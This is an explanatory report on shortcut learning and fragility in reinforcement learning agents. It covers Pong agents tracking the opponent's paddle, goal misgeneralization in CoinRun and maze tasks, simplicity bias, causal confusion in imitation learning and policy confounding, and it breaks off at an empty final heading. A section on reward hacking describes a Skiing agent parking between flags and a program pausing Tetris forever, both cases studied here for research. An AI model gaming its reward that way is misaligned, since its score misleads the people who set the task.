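# Shortcut learning and fragility in reinforcement learning agents, and robustness as the goal of mitigation

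## What is a shortcut, and when is an agent fragile?

Shortcut learning in reinforcement learning is a failure in which an agent earns high reward in training by relying on a cue that merely accompanied success, then does badly when the cue moves or disappears. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Researchers have used it to train programs that play board and video games, robot controllers and, more recently, language models that carry out tasks on a computer.

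The usual formal description is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state $s$, a full account of whatever bears on what happens next. The agent chooses an action $a$, the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$, and the agent receives a number, the reward. The agent's policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For most of the agents below it is a neural network that takes in screen images. The return is the total reward over an episode, such as one game, and later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

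$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Training adjusts the policy to raise its average return over the situations the agent meets during training, called the training distribution. The situations it meets afterwards form the test distribution, and any difference between the two distributions is a distribution shift. A policy therefore has an average return on each distribution, $J_{\text{train}}$ and $J_{\text{test}}$, and training optimises only $J_{\text{train}}$.

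### From predictions to actions

The definition of a shortcut comes from work on classifiers, networks that assign a label to an input. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training examples and on new examples from the same distribution, but fails on examples from a systematically different distribution. The intended solution works on all three. A rule that fits the training examples but fails on new examples from the same distribution (an independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., test) has overfitted.

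Geirhos and colleagues give the toy example of a network trained to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new images with the same arrangement, but did no better than chance when the shapes switched places, because it had learned to classify by location. Shape and location both predicted the correct label in training, so the images could not show that shape was the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder".

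The definition needs some adjustment for agents. The equivalent of an i.i.d. test is a new episode in the same environment, and most evaluations test nothing beyond that. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that traditional benchmarks train and test agents in identical environments, which hides any reliance on shortcuts. An agent is also scored on a whole sequence of actions, whereas a classifier is scored on individual labels. Each action changes what the agent sees next, so one wrong move can lead it into states it did not encounter in training, where it makes more mistakes.

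A policy relies on a shortcut if three conditions hold. It earns a high $J_{\text{train}}$ because some cue correlates with success in training, its $J_{\text{test}}$ falls when that correlation breaks, and some other policy would have scored well on both. Without the third condition, the fall might only mean that the test was harder.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Pong, the table-tennis game for the Atari console, is the clearest small example. Two paddles slide up and down at opposite edges of the screen and bat a ball between them. The agent gains a point when the ball passes the opponent and loses one when it misses the ball. The game ends when either side has scored 21 times, so final scores range from −21 to 21. The built-in opponent moves its paddle down if the ball is below it and up if the ball is above it.

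Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran a random player for 100,000 frames, recorded positions every tenth frame, and found a correlation of 99.6% between the height of the opponent's paddle and the height of the ball. An agent can therefore infer the ball's height from the paddle's with almost no loss of accuracy, as long as the opponent keeps moving the same way. The paddle may even be the more reliable signal, because the ball flickers on the screen.

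The researchers discovered the dependence by building agents whose decisions a person can read. These agents, called SCoBots, work from a list of the objects on the screen, compute relations such as the distance between two of them, and pick an action with a decision tree. In the Pong tree, the choice depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. To test whether ordinary deep agents, which work from pixels, had the same dependence, Delfosse and colleagues took agents already trained on the normal game and made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Deep agents trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy directly) had averaged 16.4 on the normal game, against 14.6 for a human reference player and −20.7 for random play. With the opponent hidden, both these agents and the SCoBots fell to the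 level of random play. Agents trained with DQN (deep Q-network), which estimates the return to expect from each action, dropped similarly.

An agent can play well in both the normal and the hidden version without seeing the opponent, even though the opponent's position might help it decide where to aim. SCoBots did so after a repair that removed the opponent from their list of objects. They averaged 17.5 on the normal game, against 17.2 for SCoBots that could see the opponent, so the repair did not measurably reduce performance on the game used for training.

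A harder objection applies to agents that work from pixels. They never saw a screen without an opponent in training, and networks can fail on unfamiliar images for reasons unrelated to the missing cue. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), which presents a toolkit for altering Atari games through the console's memory, tests a version of Pong that avoids most of this problem. Its "lazy" opponent stays visible but stands still after returning the ball, until the agent has hit it back. PPO agents trained on the normal game scored 16.0 on that game and −12.6 on the lazy version. PPO agents trained on the lazy version from the start reached 18.1, so the altered game is learnable. Because all the usual objects are still on screen and only the relation between paddle and ball has changed, the drop is much stronger evidence that the agents relied on the opponent's paddle. It is not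 quite proof, because the agents had also rarely seen a still paddle with a distant ball. They also kept some of their skill, since random play scores −20.1 on the lazy version.

*Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference between the two cues in causal terms. The ball's position and velocity determine where the agent's paddle has to be, while the height of the opponent's paddle is only another effect of the ball's position. If the opponent changes its behaviour, its paddle height no longer indicates where the ball is, but an agent that follows the ball itself keeps returning it.

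### Why maps of important pixels did not settle the matter

Researchers often inspect a network with an importance map, also called a saliency map, which marks the parts of the image that most affect the network's output. The map shows which inputs matter, but not how the network uses them. For the Pong agents of Delfosse and colleagues, these maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. A sound policy that tracks the ball and uses the opponent's position only to aim would produce such a map, but so would a policy that uses the opponent's position to work out where the ball is.

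Saliency maps have also led researchers to the right suspicion about other agents. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) studied a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time. As the ball approached, the agent's saliency lay almost entirely on its own paddle rather than on the ball, and the researchers concluded that it had overfitted to one fully predictable opponent. The maps in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) show another Pong agent attending to the scoreboard and the opponent's paddle, neither of which it needs to win. The maps differed from study to study, and each time the researchers had to supply the explanation themselves.

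Researchers had some suspicion before 2024 that Pong agents relied on the opponent's paddle, although Delfosse and colleagues describe the problem as previously unknown. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) describes a custom-built Pong with two kinds of opponent. Against one that tracked the ball only as it approached, the baseline agent never scored above 15 points in 10,000 training iterations. Against one that tracked the ball all the time, agents often scored the full 21 after about 6,000. The paper suggests that the second group may have been using the opponent's paddle as an extra indicator of the ball and would generalize poorly. The later work added an intervention, changing only the opponent and checking whether the agent's score held up.

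### Capability failure, goal misgeneralization and reward hacking

A low score after a change can come from different faults. One is a capability failure, in which the agent no longer acts competently. For example, when the opponent in Pong is hidden, the agent cannot return the ball and plays no better than chance.

In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on the platform game CoinRun with the coin always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the right and generally ignored it. "Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, state that their definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally or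 to want anything. Distinguishing this failure from incompetence still matters in practice. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment. A better model should reduce incompetent behaviour, but if the agent plans towards the wrong goal, the better model may only help it reach that goal.

The two are not always easy to tell apart. Delfosse and colleagues class the Pong result as a misaligned goal, in which the agent has learned to follow the opponent's paddle. That reading would fit the lazy version if the agent's paddle kept lining up neatly with a motionless opponent, but whether it does cannot be determined from scores alone.

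Reward hacking is a different fault, because the flaw is in the reward. In the Atari game Skiing, Delfosse and colleagues wanted an agent to pass between pairs of flags, so they added a reward based on its horizontal distance to the next two flags. The agent learned to stop between the flags and stay there, which earned the reward as defined and involved no distribution shift.

Geirhos and colleagues count reward hacking as a form of shortcut learning, and give the example of a program that paused Tetris indefinitely so as never to lose. This broader usage is reasonable, since in both cases a system finds an unintended route to a high score. This report separates the two because they become visible at different times and need different fixes. An observer can see during training that something is wrong with the skier, and can rewrite the reward. The Pong agent looks good throughout training,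 and its reward needs no correction because the agent loses a point for a missed ball whatever the opponent does. The rest of this report is mainly about agents that fail even though their reward is correct in training.

### Measuring fragility

An agent is fragile if it loses a large part of its return under a change that leaves the task intact or makes it easier. The qualification matters, because a faster ball would lower almost anyone's score at Pong and would reveal little about how the agent plays. Blüml and colleagues, who ran such tests on many Atari games, take people as the yardstick: a change counts as a simplification if human scores hold steady or rise. They measure the agent's loss relative to random play,

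$$PC = \frac{(M_{\text{mod}} - R_{\text{mod}}) - (M_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}})}{|M_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}}|}$$

where $M$ is the agent's score and $R$ the score of random play, each on the modified and the original game. A value of zero means no change, and −100% means that the agent has become no better than random.

Measured relative to random play, which scores −20.7 on normal Pong and −20.1 on the lazy version, the performance of the PPO agents in *HackAtari* fell by about 80% on the lazy version. By the same measure, human players improved by roughly 13%, with raw scores going from −13.7 to −12.2. The humans were poor players, and the agents scored about as well as they did on the lazy version, so the evidence of fragility is the size of the agents' drop, not their final score. The human results are also weak evidence that the task had not become harder, because some games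 had as few as three players and scores varied widely. PPO agents trained on the lazy version reached 18.1, which is stronger evidence.

Blüml and colleagues tested agents from six training algorithms against the lazy opponent. C51, i-DQN and MDQN are based on DQN, while IMPALA gathers experience from many copies of the game at once. The last column gives the result of their formula, using the two random-play scores above.

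| Algorithm | Normal Pong | Lazy opponent | Change relative to random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | −87% |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | −72% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | −87% |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | −95% |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 | −90% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | −12% |

Five of the six algorithms' scores collapse on the lazy game. IMPALA's hardly changes, and the confidence intervals around its two scores overlap (7 to 11 on the normal game, 1 to 10 on the lazy one). Its agents trained against the same ball-following opponent as the others, so a near-perfect cue does not guarantee that an agent will come to depend on it. IMPALA also played the normal game much worse than most of the others, but C51 was weak too and still collapsed. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's way of collecting data and its smoother policy updates may be responsible, but they leave the explanation to future work.

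Fragility is measured by an agent's scores, and a shortcut is one possible cause of it. An agent can also lose return without relying on a misleading cue, for example because a certain colour was absent from its training. An agent that depends on a shortcut will look robust under any change that leaves its cue in place.

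## Why does maximising reward leave shortcuts in place?

Against the built-in opponent, a Pong agent that follows the opponent's paddle makes almost the same moves as one that follows the ball, so the two earn almost the same return. Two policies that choose the same actions in every state reached during training have identical $J_{\text{train}}$, even if they would act differently elsewhere. More training on the same states doesn't favour either policy, so something other than reward determines which one the agent learns.

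### Many policies with one score

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do equally well on new data from the training distribution. The paper covers supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples labelled with the right answer.

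Underspecification differs from a conflict built into the data. One network for diagnosing skin cancer relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs do not show, so the most accurate predictor on such data has to use the ink, and every well-trained network should share the fault. In an underspecified problem, a sound predictor would score just as well as the faulty one, but training has no basis for choosing it. Pong looks underspecified, since the SCoBots that could not see the opponent played the normal game as well as those that could.

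Retraining the network several times can help to tell the two explanations apart. A conflict in the data should produce the same defect every time. With underspecification, networks that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of training, can score alike in training but behave differently after a shift. D'Amour and colleagues found this variation in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

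Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, ran the same kind of test on agents. They built on a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which agents learned to reach a yellow line. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, those agents reliably chose the gem, as if they had learned colour and not shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek shrank the mazes to 5×5 squares and trained 100 agents, changing only the seed, which set both the initial weights and the training levels. Most again preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many agents chose it and others chose the gem, and most in both groups still moved efficiently.

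This is partly because of how images are stored. The network receives three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is red plus green. An agent can therefore detect a yellow line through either the red or the green grid, and nothing in the task favours one over the other. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested agents on black backgrounds and found that an agent's preference between a red and a green line accounted for a little over half of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line ($R^2 = 0.56$), with the rest unexplained. They also found that of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable, so a study that trains five or ten agents could easily miss this behaviour.

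### The pull of easily learned features

When two cues are about equally easy to learn, chance can determine which one a model learns. When one is much easier, models tend to learn that one consistently, a tendency known as simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured this bias in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, using data for which they could define simplicity exactly. A feature was simpler if a boundary separating the classes by that feature alone needed fewer straight pieces.

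Another, more natural test used images with a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. The photographs alone were enough for a network to reach 95.4% accuracy. Networks of four designs learned to classify the combined images perfectly, but they used only the digits. Shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance, while shuffling the photographs had no effect.

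In a further test on synthetic data, the simple feature was right only 95% of the time, while each complex feature was always right. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data, although networks trained without that feature reached 100%. Simplicity bias can therefore make networks favour a simpler feature even when it is less accurate, as well as when the features are equally accurate.

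One proposed mechanism is gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). If a classifier gives probability $p$ to the correct label, training on that example with the usual cross-entropy loss pushes the label's score up with strength $1-p$. An easy feature that raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.99 cuts the push from 0.5 to 0.01, which leaves little signal for learning anything else from that example. The 2018 paper demonstrated this with brightened pictures of dogs and darkened pictures of cats. The network trained on them classified by brightness alone. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), a slight shift of the training points made one feature sufficient, and the network stopped using a second feature it had relied on before the shift.

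All of this evidence comes from classifiers, and much of it from artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, attribute the reliance on artificial data to the lack of a general, rigorous definition of a feature. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, note that earlier proofs needed strong assumptions about the dataset. Both papers extend the theory, but only for networks with a single hidden layer. Shah and colleagues hypothesise, but have not shown, that the misleading cues in real tasks are usually the simple ones.

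More data can overcome the bias towards simple rules under some conditions. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as compression, which minimises the length of the rule plus the length of whatever the rule fails to predict. With more examples, a complex rule that makes fewer errors eventually saves more length than it adds. So a larger sample won't displace a shortcut that makes no errors in training, because the complex rule saves nothing.

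For reinforcement learning the evidence is thinner. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, describe the direct study of this bias in the field as "less explored". They analyse an idealised learner that, after $n$ episodes, favours the kind of policy with the lowest value of

$$F_n \approx nG + \lambda \log n$$

where $G$ is the policy's regret, the gap between its average return and the best achievable, and $\lambda$ measures its complexity. A simple policy with higher regret beats a complex one with lower regret until $n/\log n$ exceeds the difference in complexity divided by the difference in regret. If the situations that expose the simple policy become half as common, the difference in regret halves and this threshold doubles.

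Elliott and colleagues tested the prediction with a simulated mouse on an open grid of 11 by 11 squares. The cheese was in the top-left corner in some episodes and at a random position in the others. The agents typically learned in three stages. At first they moved up or left at random, regardless of where the cheese was. Then they headed for the corner and collected the cheese if it was on the way. Finally, they went straight to the cheese. If training had stopped at the second stage, the agents would still have sought the corner. Across 25 agents, with random positions in 60% of episodes, average estimated complexity rose from 28 in the first stage to 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

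This is direct evidence that reinforcement learning agents learn simple policies first, though it comes from a very small task. Agents skipped the middle stage under some training settings, and the link between the idealised learner and the gradient-based training of real agents is still unproven.

### Nearly optimal in training, wrong in deployment

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) works out how much return an agent can lose after training by following a shortcut that lost it almost none during training. Its example is also a mouse, in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. The true goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner, which earns nearly the same return in training.

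They sort levels, here maze layouts, into two types. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, as when the cheese is in the corner. In a distinguishing level, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a return under the true goal that is more than $C$ below the best possible, with returns scaled between 0 and 1. The definition requires only one such policy because some mazes have several shortest routes to the corner, and only some of those routes pass the cheese.

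| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | share of distinguishing levels in training | 0.01 |
| $\beta$ | share of distinguishing levels in deployment | 0.9 |
| $C$ | return that the proxy policy loses, at the least, in a distinguishing level | 0.5 |
| $\varepsilon$ | distance from the best training return at which training may stop | 0.02 |

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is there because real training has a finite budget and seldom finds an exactly optimal policy. By Theorem 1 of the paper, if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best training return is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and loses more than $\beta C$ under the true goal.

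The proof constructs the policy. Let $\pi$ always go to the corner, by a route that misses the cheese wherever the level allows a loss greater than $C$, and let $\pi^*$ be optimal for the true goal in every level. In the 99% of training levels that are non-distinguishing, $\pi$ loses nothing. In the other 1% it can lose at most the whole return, which is 1, so

$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi) \ge J_{\text{train}}(\pi^*) - \alpha = J_{\text{train}}(\pi^*) - 0.01$$

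A loss of 0.01 is inside the tolerance of 0.02, so training may stop at this policy. In deployment, 90% of levels each cost it more than 0.5:

$$J_{\text{deploy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{deploy}}(\pi^*) - \beta C = J_{\text{deploy}}(\pi^*) - 0.45$$

The theorem establishes that such a policy is among the acceptable ones, but not that training will find it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say explicitly that they do not model the learner's inductive bias, its built-in preference for some solutions over others. The policy that always goes to the cheese is also acceptable and earns slightly more, so predicting which one appears requires a further premise, such as simplicity bias. In the same paper's maze experiments, ordinary training did produce corner-seeking agents when distinguishing levels were rare. The paper also proves that an objective based on the worst expected regret rules out a loss larger than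 $\varepsilon$.

When $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ are both zero, the problem is pure underspecification, and even a perfect optimiser may return the corner-seeker because it loses no return on any training level. If $\varepsilon$ is zero but training includes any distinguishing levels, a perfect optimiser must reject it. The condition $\alpha \le \varepsilon$ is sufficient for the corner-seeker to stay within tolerance, but not necessary. If missing the cheese lost the agent 0.6 of the return instead of all of it, the corner-seeker would stay within a tolerance of 0.02 until distinguishing levels made up about 3% of training.

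### Agents that learn without reward

The argument so far does not depend on reward specifically, and agents trained without reward make similar mistakes. In imitation learning, an agent learns from recordings of an expert. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict the expert's action from what the expert observed. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network whose input includes the light may learn to brake when it is on, which predicts the recorded actions well but is useless on the road. This error, known as causal confusion, is to mistake something that merely accompanies the expert's action for its cause.

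De Haan and colleagues produced the effect on purpose by giving some imitators an extra input, the expert's previous action. They printed it on the screen as a small number in three Atari games, including Pong, and added it to the observations in two simulated control tasks, MountainCar (driving a weak car up a hill) and Hopper (controlling a one-legged robot). The previous action is a good predictor of the next one because experts often continue what they are doing. All the imitators predicted unseen parts of the recordings almost perfectly, but those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions better than the others but scored lower when they played.

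The paper also reprints results from an earlier study of simulated driving, where nobody had planted a cue. A network that saw the car's recent positions predicted unseen parts of the demonstrations better than one that did not, but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) notes that researchers inserted the false cue in the original demonstrations by hand, and argues that copying the previous action is a widespread problem when imitators can see past observations.

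*CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot learning to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to locate the cup by looking at the bowl, much as the Pong agents located the ball by the paddle. Researchers are still proposing remedies. *GABRIL* (2025), for example, uses human gaze to direct the imitator's attention.

### What reward adds

An expert's recorded action does not explain why it was right, so the missing explanation is common to both kinds of learning. The difference lies in how much the learner finds out when it is wrong. Suppose the mouse reaches a junction where one turn leads to the cheese and the other to the corner, and its policy takes the turn to the cheese with probability $p$. A label naming the correct turn pushes the policy towards it with strength $1-p$. If the correct turn is worth $\Delta$ more return than the other,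 the slope of the expected return is instead

$$p(1-p)\Delta$$

A mouse with a firm habit of going to the corner might take the better turn with probability $p = 0.01$. The label then pushes it toward that turn with a strength of 0.99, but the reward pushes with a strength of only about $0.01\Delta$, because the mouse hardly ever tries the turn. Reward therefore gives the weakest correction to an agent that is confidently wrong.

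Sparse reward makes shortcuts more likely to persist. In the grid task of Elliott and colleagues, the mouse receives 1 for reaching the cheese and nothing otherwise, and the training rule multiplies the adjustment for each action by the reward that follows it. An episode in which the mouse walks to the corner and misses the cheese therefore leaves the policy unchanged. Algorithms such as PPO compare the return with an estimate of the expected return, so an episode with a lower return than expected does push the policy away from the actions taken. However, it still does not identify which of the many moves was the mistake, or what the agent should have done.

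Averaging returns also hides rare failures from the people who choose between agents. Suppose two agents' true average returns differ by 0.01, as in the worked example, and each agent's returns have a standard deviation of 0.3 across episodes. Each agent would have to play about 7,200 episodes before the expected gap was twice its standard error. These calculations explain why reward could make shortcuts harder to remove, but none of the experiments above measures the size of the effect in practice.

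Reward can also expose a false cue. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network to imitate an expert using any chosen subset of its inputs, then let it act in the environment and compared subsets by total reward per episode, without needing rewards for individual steps. In MountainCar and Hopper, tens of episodes brought performance close to that of imitators without the planted cue, and the method identified the true causes of the expert's actions. The search worked because the false cue fails as soon as the imitator acts for itself, which lowers the return. In ordinary Pong, the opponent's paddle keeps following the ball throughout training, so a search over returns would find little evidence against using the paddle as a cue.

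However, letting the agent act does not always help, because an agent that gathers its own experience can also create new correlations by settling into a habit.

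## How does an agent's own behaviour create false correlations?

The opponent's paddle in Pong follows the ball whatever the agent does, so that false cue exists before training begins. An agent can also create a false cue by settling into a routine. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. An agent's policy influences both its past and future observations, so the policy can create a correlation between two things that the environment alone does not connect.

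The main example is a small grid called the Frozen T-Maze. A green or purple signal at the start shows which of two goals at the far end is the right one. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the right goal, −1 for reaching the wrong one, and −0.1 for every step. It always sees its own location but sees the signal only at the start, so it seems to need to remember the colour all the way.

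While the agent still moves at random, it must remember the signal, because it can be in any cell after either colour. With practice it settles on one short path for each colour, moving up after green and down after purple. Its location then reveals the colour, since it is on the upper path only if the signal was green. It can forget the signal after its first move and still reach the right goal every time. This works only because the two paths never meet. The maze has other equally short routes, and an agent whose two routes overlapped would still have to remember the signal.

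Suau and colleagues then put a patch of ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slide from one path to the other. An agent that remembers a green signal still heads for the green goal, but an agent that goes by location is now on the purple path and walks to the purple goal. The ice changes the maze only to force the agent onto a route it could have taken in the original. Suau and colleagues call the second agent's mistake a failure of out-of-trajectory generalization, because the agent cannot cope with a different route through the same environment.

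### Observing a location and setting it

The formal account treats a state $s$ as a list of variables. In the T-Maze the list is the whole history of locations, signals and actions. A state representation $\Phi(s)$ keeps some of these variables and drops the rest. It is Markov if the variables it keeps predict the next reward and the next representation as well as the full state does, for every state $s$, action $a$ and next state $s'$:

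$$R(s,a) = R(\Phi(s),a) \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr(\Phi(s') \mid s,a) = \Pr(\Phi(s') \mid \Phi(s),a)$$

The original signal and the current location together form a Markov representation of the T-Maze. This representation is minimal because the equations would not hold without both variables.

A $\pi$-Markov representation has to satisfy the same equations only in the states that the policy $\pi$ visits and for the actions that $\pi$ takes there. Under the settled policy, location alone meets this weaker condition from the first step onwards.

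To tell the two apart, Suau and colleagues borrow the do-operator from the study of causal inference. Observing $\Phi(s)$ means looking only at the states with those values that the policy actually visits. Setting it, written $\text{do}(\Phi(s))$, means considering every state with those values, visited or not. The policy confounds the representation if, for some state and action,

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s),a) \neq R^{\pi}(\text{do}(\Phi(s)),a)$$

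or if the same mismatch appears in the probabilities of the next representation. Suppose we observe a well-practised agent at the green goal. Its reward must be +1, because it goes there only after a green signal. If we place an agent at the green goal ourselves, the reward may be +1 or −1, since the location no longer carries any information about the signal.

By Theorem 1 of the paper, $\pi$ confounds any $\pi$-Markov representation that uses only some of the variables in a minimal Markov representation. The proof is by contradiction. Without confounding, observing and setting would always agree, so the representation would predict correctly even in states that $\pi$ never visits, which would make it Markov in the full sense. This is impossible because the representation lacks some of the minimal representation's variables, and none of those can be dropped without losing the Markov property.

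The theorem does not prove that a network will drop the variable, since an agent that still remembers the signal earns exactly the same return. This is another underspecified problem, and it became underspecified during training. Suau and colleagues suggest that the network may forget what it learned under earlier policies, because by then it is training on many copies of the same few trajectories.

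A settled policy can also make an otherwise useless variable informative. In another of their examples, an agent crosses a grid while avoiding penalty cells, and it can see a clock. If it always starts in the same cell and makes the same moves, it can work out its position from the time and choose every action by the clock alone. If its route varied, it could not work out its position this way.

### Results in three grid worlds

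Suau and colleagues tested agents in the T-Maze and two other small grids. In Key2Door, the agent must collect a key at one end of a corridor, then open a door at the other. In training it always starts at the key's end, so it has the key by the time it nears the door. In evaluation it starts near the door without the key. In Diversion, the agent crosses a grid of seven columns and two rows, and it sees both its column and its row. Its best route in training stays in the top row, so it can learn to ignore the row. In evaluation, a diversion sign forces it into the bottom row. The agent needs no memory in Diversion, which shows that policy confounding can also affect information the agent can see.

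The experiment compared PPO, which learns only from episodes that its current policy has just played, with DQN, which learns from a replay buffer of past experience that also includes episodes played by older policies. Over 10 random seeds, PPO's return in the evaluation versions at first rose along with its training return, then fell as the agent committed to one route. DQN with a buffer of 100,000 experiences still performed optimally in both the original and evaluation versions long after its policy had settled. The original environments therefore contained enough information to learn behaviour that works in the altered ones.

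When the buffer held only the last 10,000 experiences, the agent's recent and very similar episodes soon filled it, and DQN's return on the icy maze fell too. DQN recovered with the small buffer when the share of random actions stayed at 10% until the end of training, instead of falling to zero as in the original schedule. PPO also performed well in the T-Maze when a random action replaced its chosen one 20% of the time.

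Suau and colleagues separately tested whether PPO had forgotten the signal, because a fall in return does not prove that it had. They gave the policy the same recent observations twice, once with the true signal and once with the other colour, and measured how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, swapping the signal had a large effect at the top right of the maze. By 100,000 steps, the effect there had disappeared, while the effect at the starting cell had grown. The agent had learned to use the signal near the end of the route and then stopped using it there. This test is the paper's best evidence for the proposed mechanism because it changes only the signal.

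Noise helped in Diversion, but not in Key2Door. Figures in *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) for a slightly different version of Key2Door suggest a reason. Even an agent that moves completely at random has the key 83.2% of the time when it is at the door, because it starts close to the key and far from the door. If the agent takes the better of its two actions 90% of the time, that figure rises to 99.9%. Replacing 20% of a settled agent's actions with random ones leaves it taking the better action roughly 90% of the time, because half of the random actions are right anyway. The agent would still arrive without the key only about once in a thousand times, so it would seldom learn what to do in that case.

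### The effect of the update rule

*Breaking Habits* also asks why PPO did so badly. The simplest training rule strengthens each action in proportion to its Q-value, the return that follows from taking that action in that state. PPO normally compares this with the expected return, and the difference is called the advantage:

$$A = Q(s,a) - V(\Phi(s))$$

Here $V(\Phi(s))$ is the average return over all the states that the agent's representation treats as the same. If an agent at the door considers only its location, this average includes arrivals both with and without the key. Moving right at the door has a Q-value of 1 with the key and 0 without it under any policy, but the advantages change as the habit forms.

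| Probability of the better action | Probability of having the key at the door | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

With Q-values, every successful arrival reinforces moving right at full strength, while the rare failure has no effect because its value is 0. With advantages, routine successes have almost no effect and a failure has a strong one. The two rules would produce the same update if averaged over unlimited experience. They differ in practice because training uses small batches, and a batch may contain no failures.

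In Suau's experiments, PPO agents trained on advantages did well in the evaluation versions of all three grid worlds, while agents trained on Q-values did poorly. The earlier PPO agents had also used advantages but failed. Suau hypothesises that they failed because most PPO programs rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which removes the difference between common and rare cases. When he switched this rescaling on in Key2Door, the agents trained on advantages failed too. Larger batches helped the agents trained on Q-values in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the T-Maze.

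So a minor programming choice can determine whether the habit forms, at least in these grids. Suau draws no conclusion about more complex environments and notes that using advantages does not guarantee a causal representation. Under either rule, an agent that never reaches the door without the key would have no failures to learn from.

### Memorised games

Researchers had found agents that depended on their usual trajectories before anyone described policy confounding. In almost all Atari games, the emulator starts from the same state every time, and the same sequence of actions always has the same outcome. An agent's past actions therefore determine what the screen shows, so it can play from memory without looking at the screen.

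*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates this with an algorithm called the Brute. It records every sequence of moves it has tried, replays the best one, and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better one. In an earlier evaluation, the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

One remedy is sticky actions, where at each step the emulator has a 25% chance of ignoring the agent's new action and repeating the previous one. The same sequence of choices can then lead to different outcomes, so the agent has to respond to what happens. With sticky actions, the Brute's score fell from 6,909 to 308 in Asterix and from 1,432 to 148 in Space Invaders. DQN's score changed much less, from 3,501 to 3,123 in Asterix and from 673 to 687 in Space Invaders. A common alternative is to begin each game with a random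 number of idle moves, but the game stays deterministic after that, so algorithms like the Brute still do well.

DQN agents trained on the deterministic games may still have learned some of their behaviour by rote. Machado and colleagues trained and scored each algorithm under the same conditions, so their result shows that DQN can learn with sticky actions, not that an agent trained without them could cope when they appeared. They also reproduce results from an earlier experiment by Hausknecht and Stone that tests this more directly. Networks that had learned to play 61 deterministic games by memorisation did significantly worse under several mild kinds of randomness. Networks trained with some randomness scored lower on the deterministic games but held up better when conditions varied.

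### Taking over from a stranger

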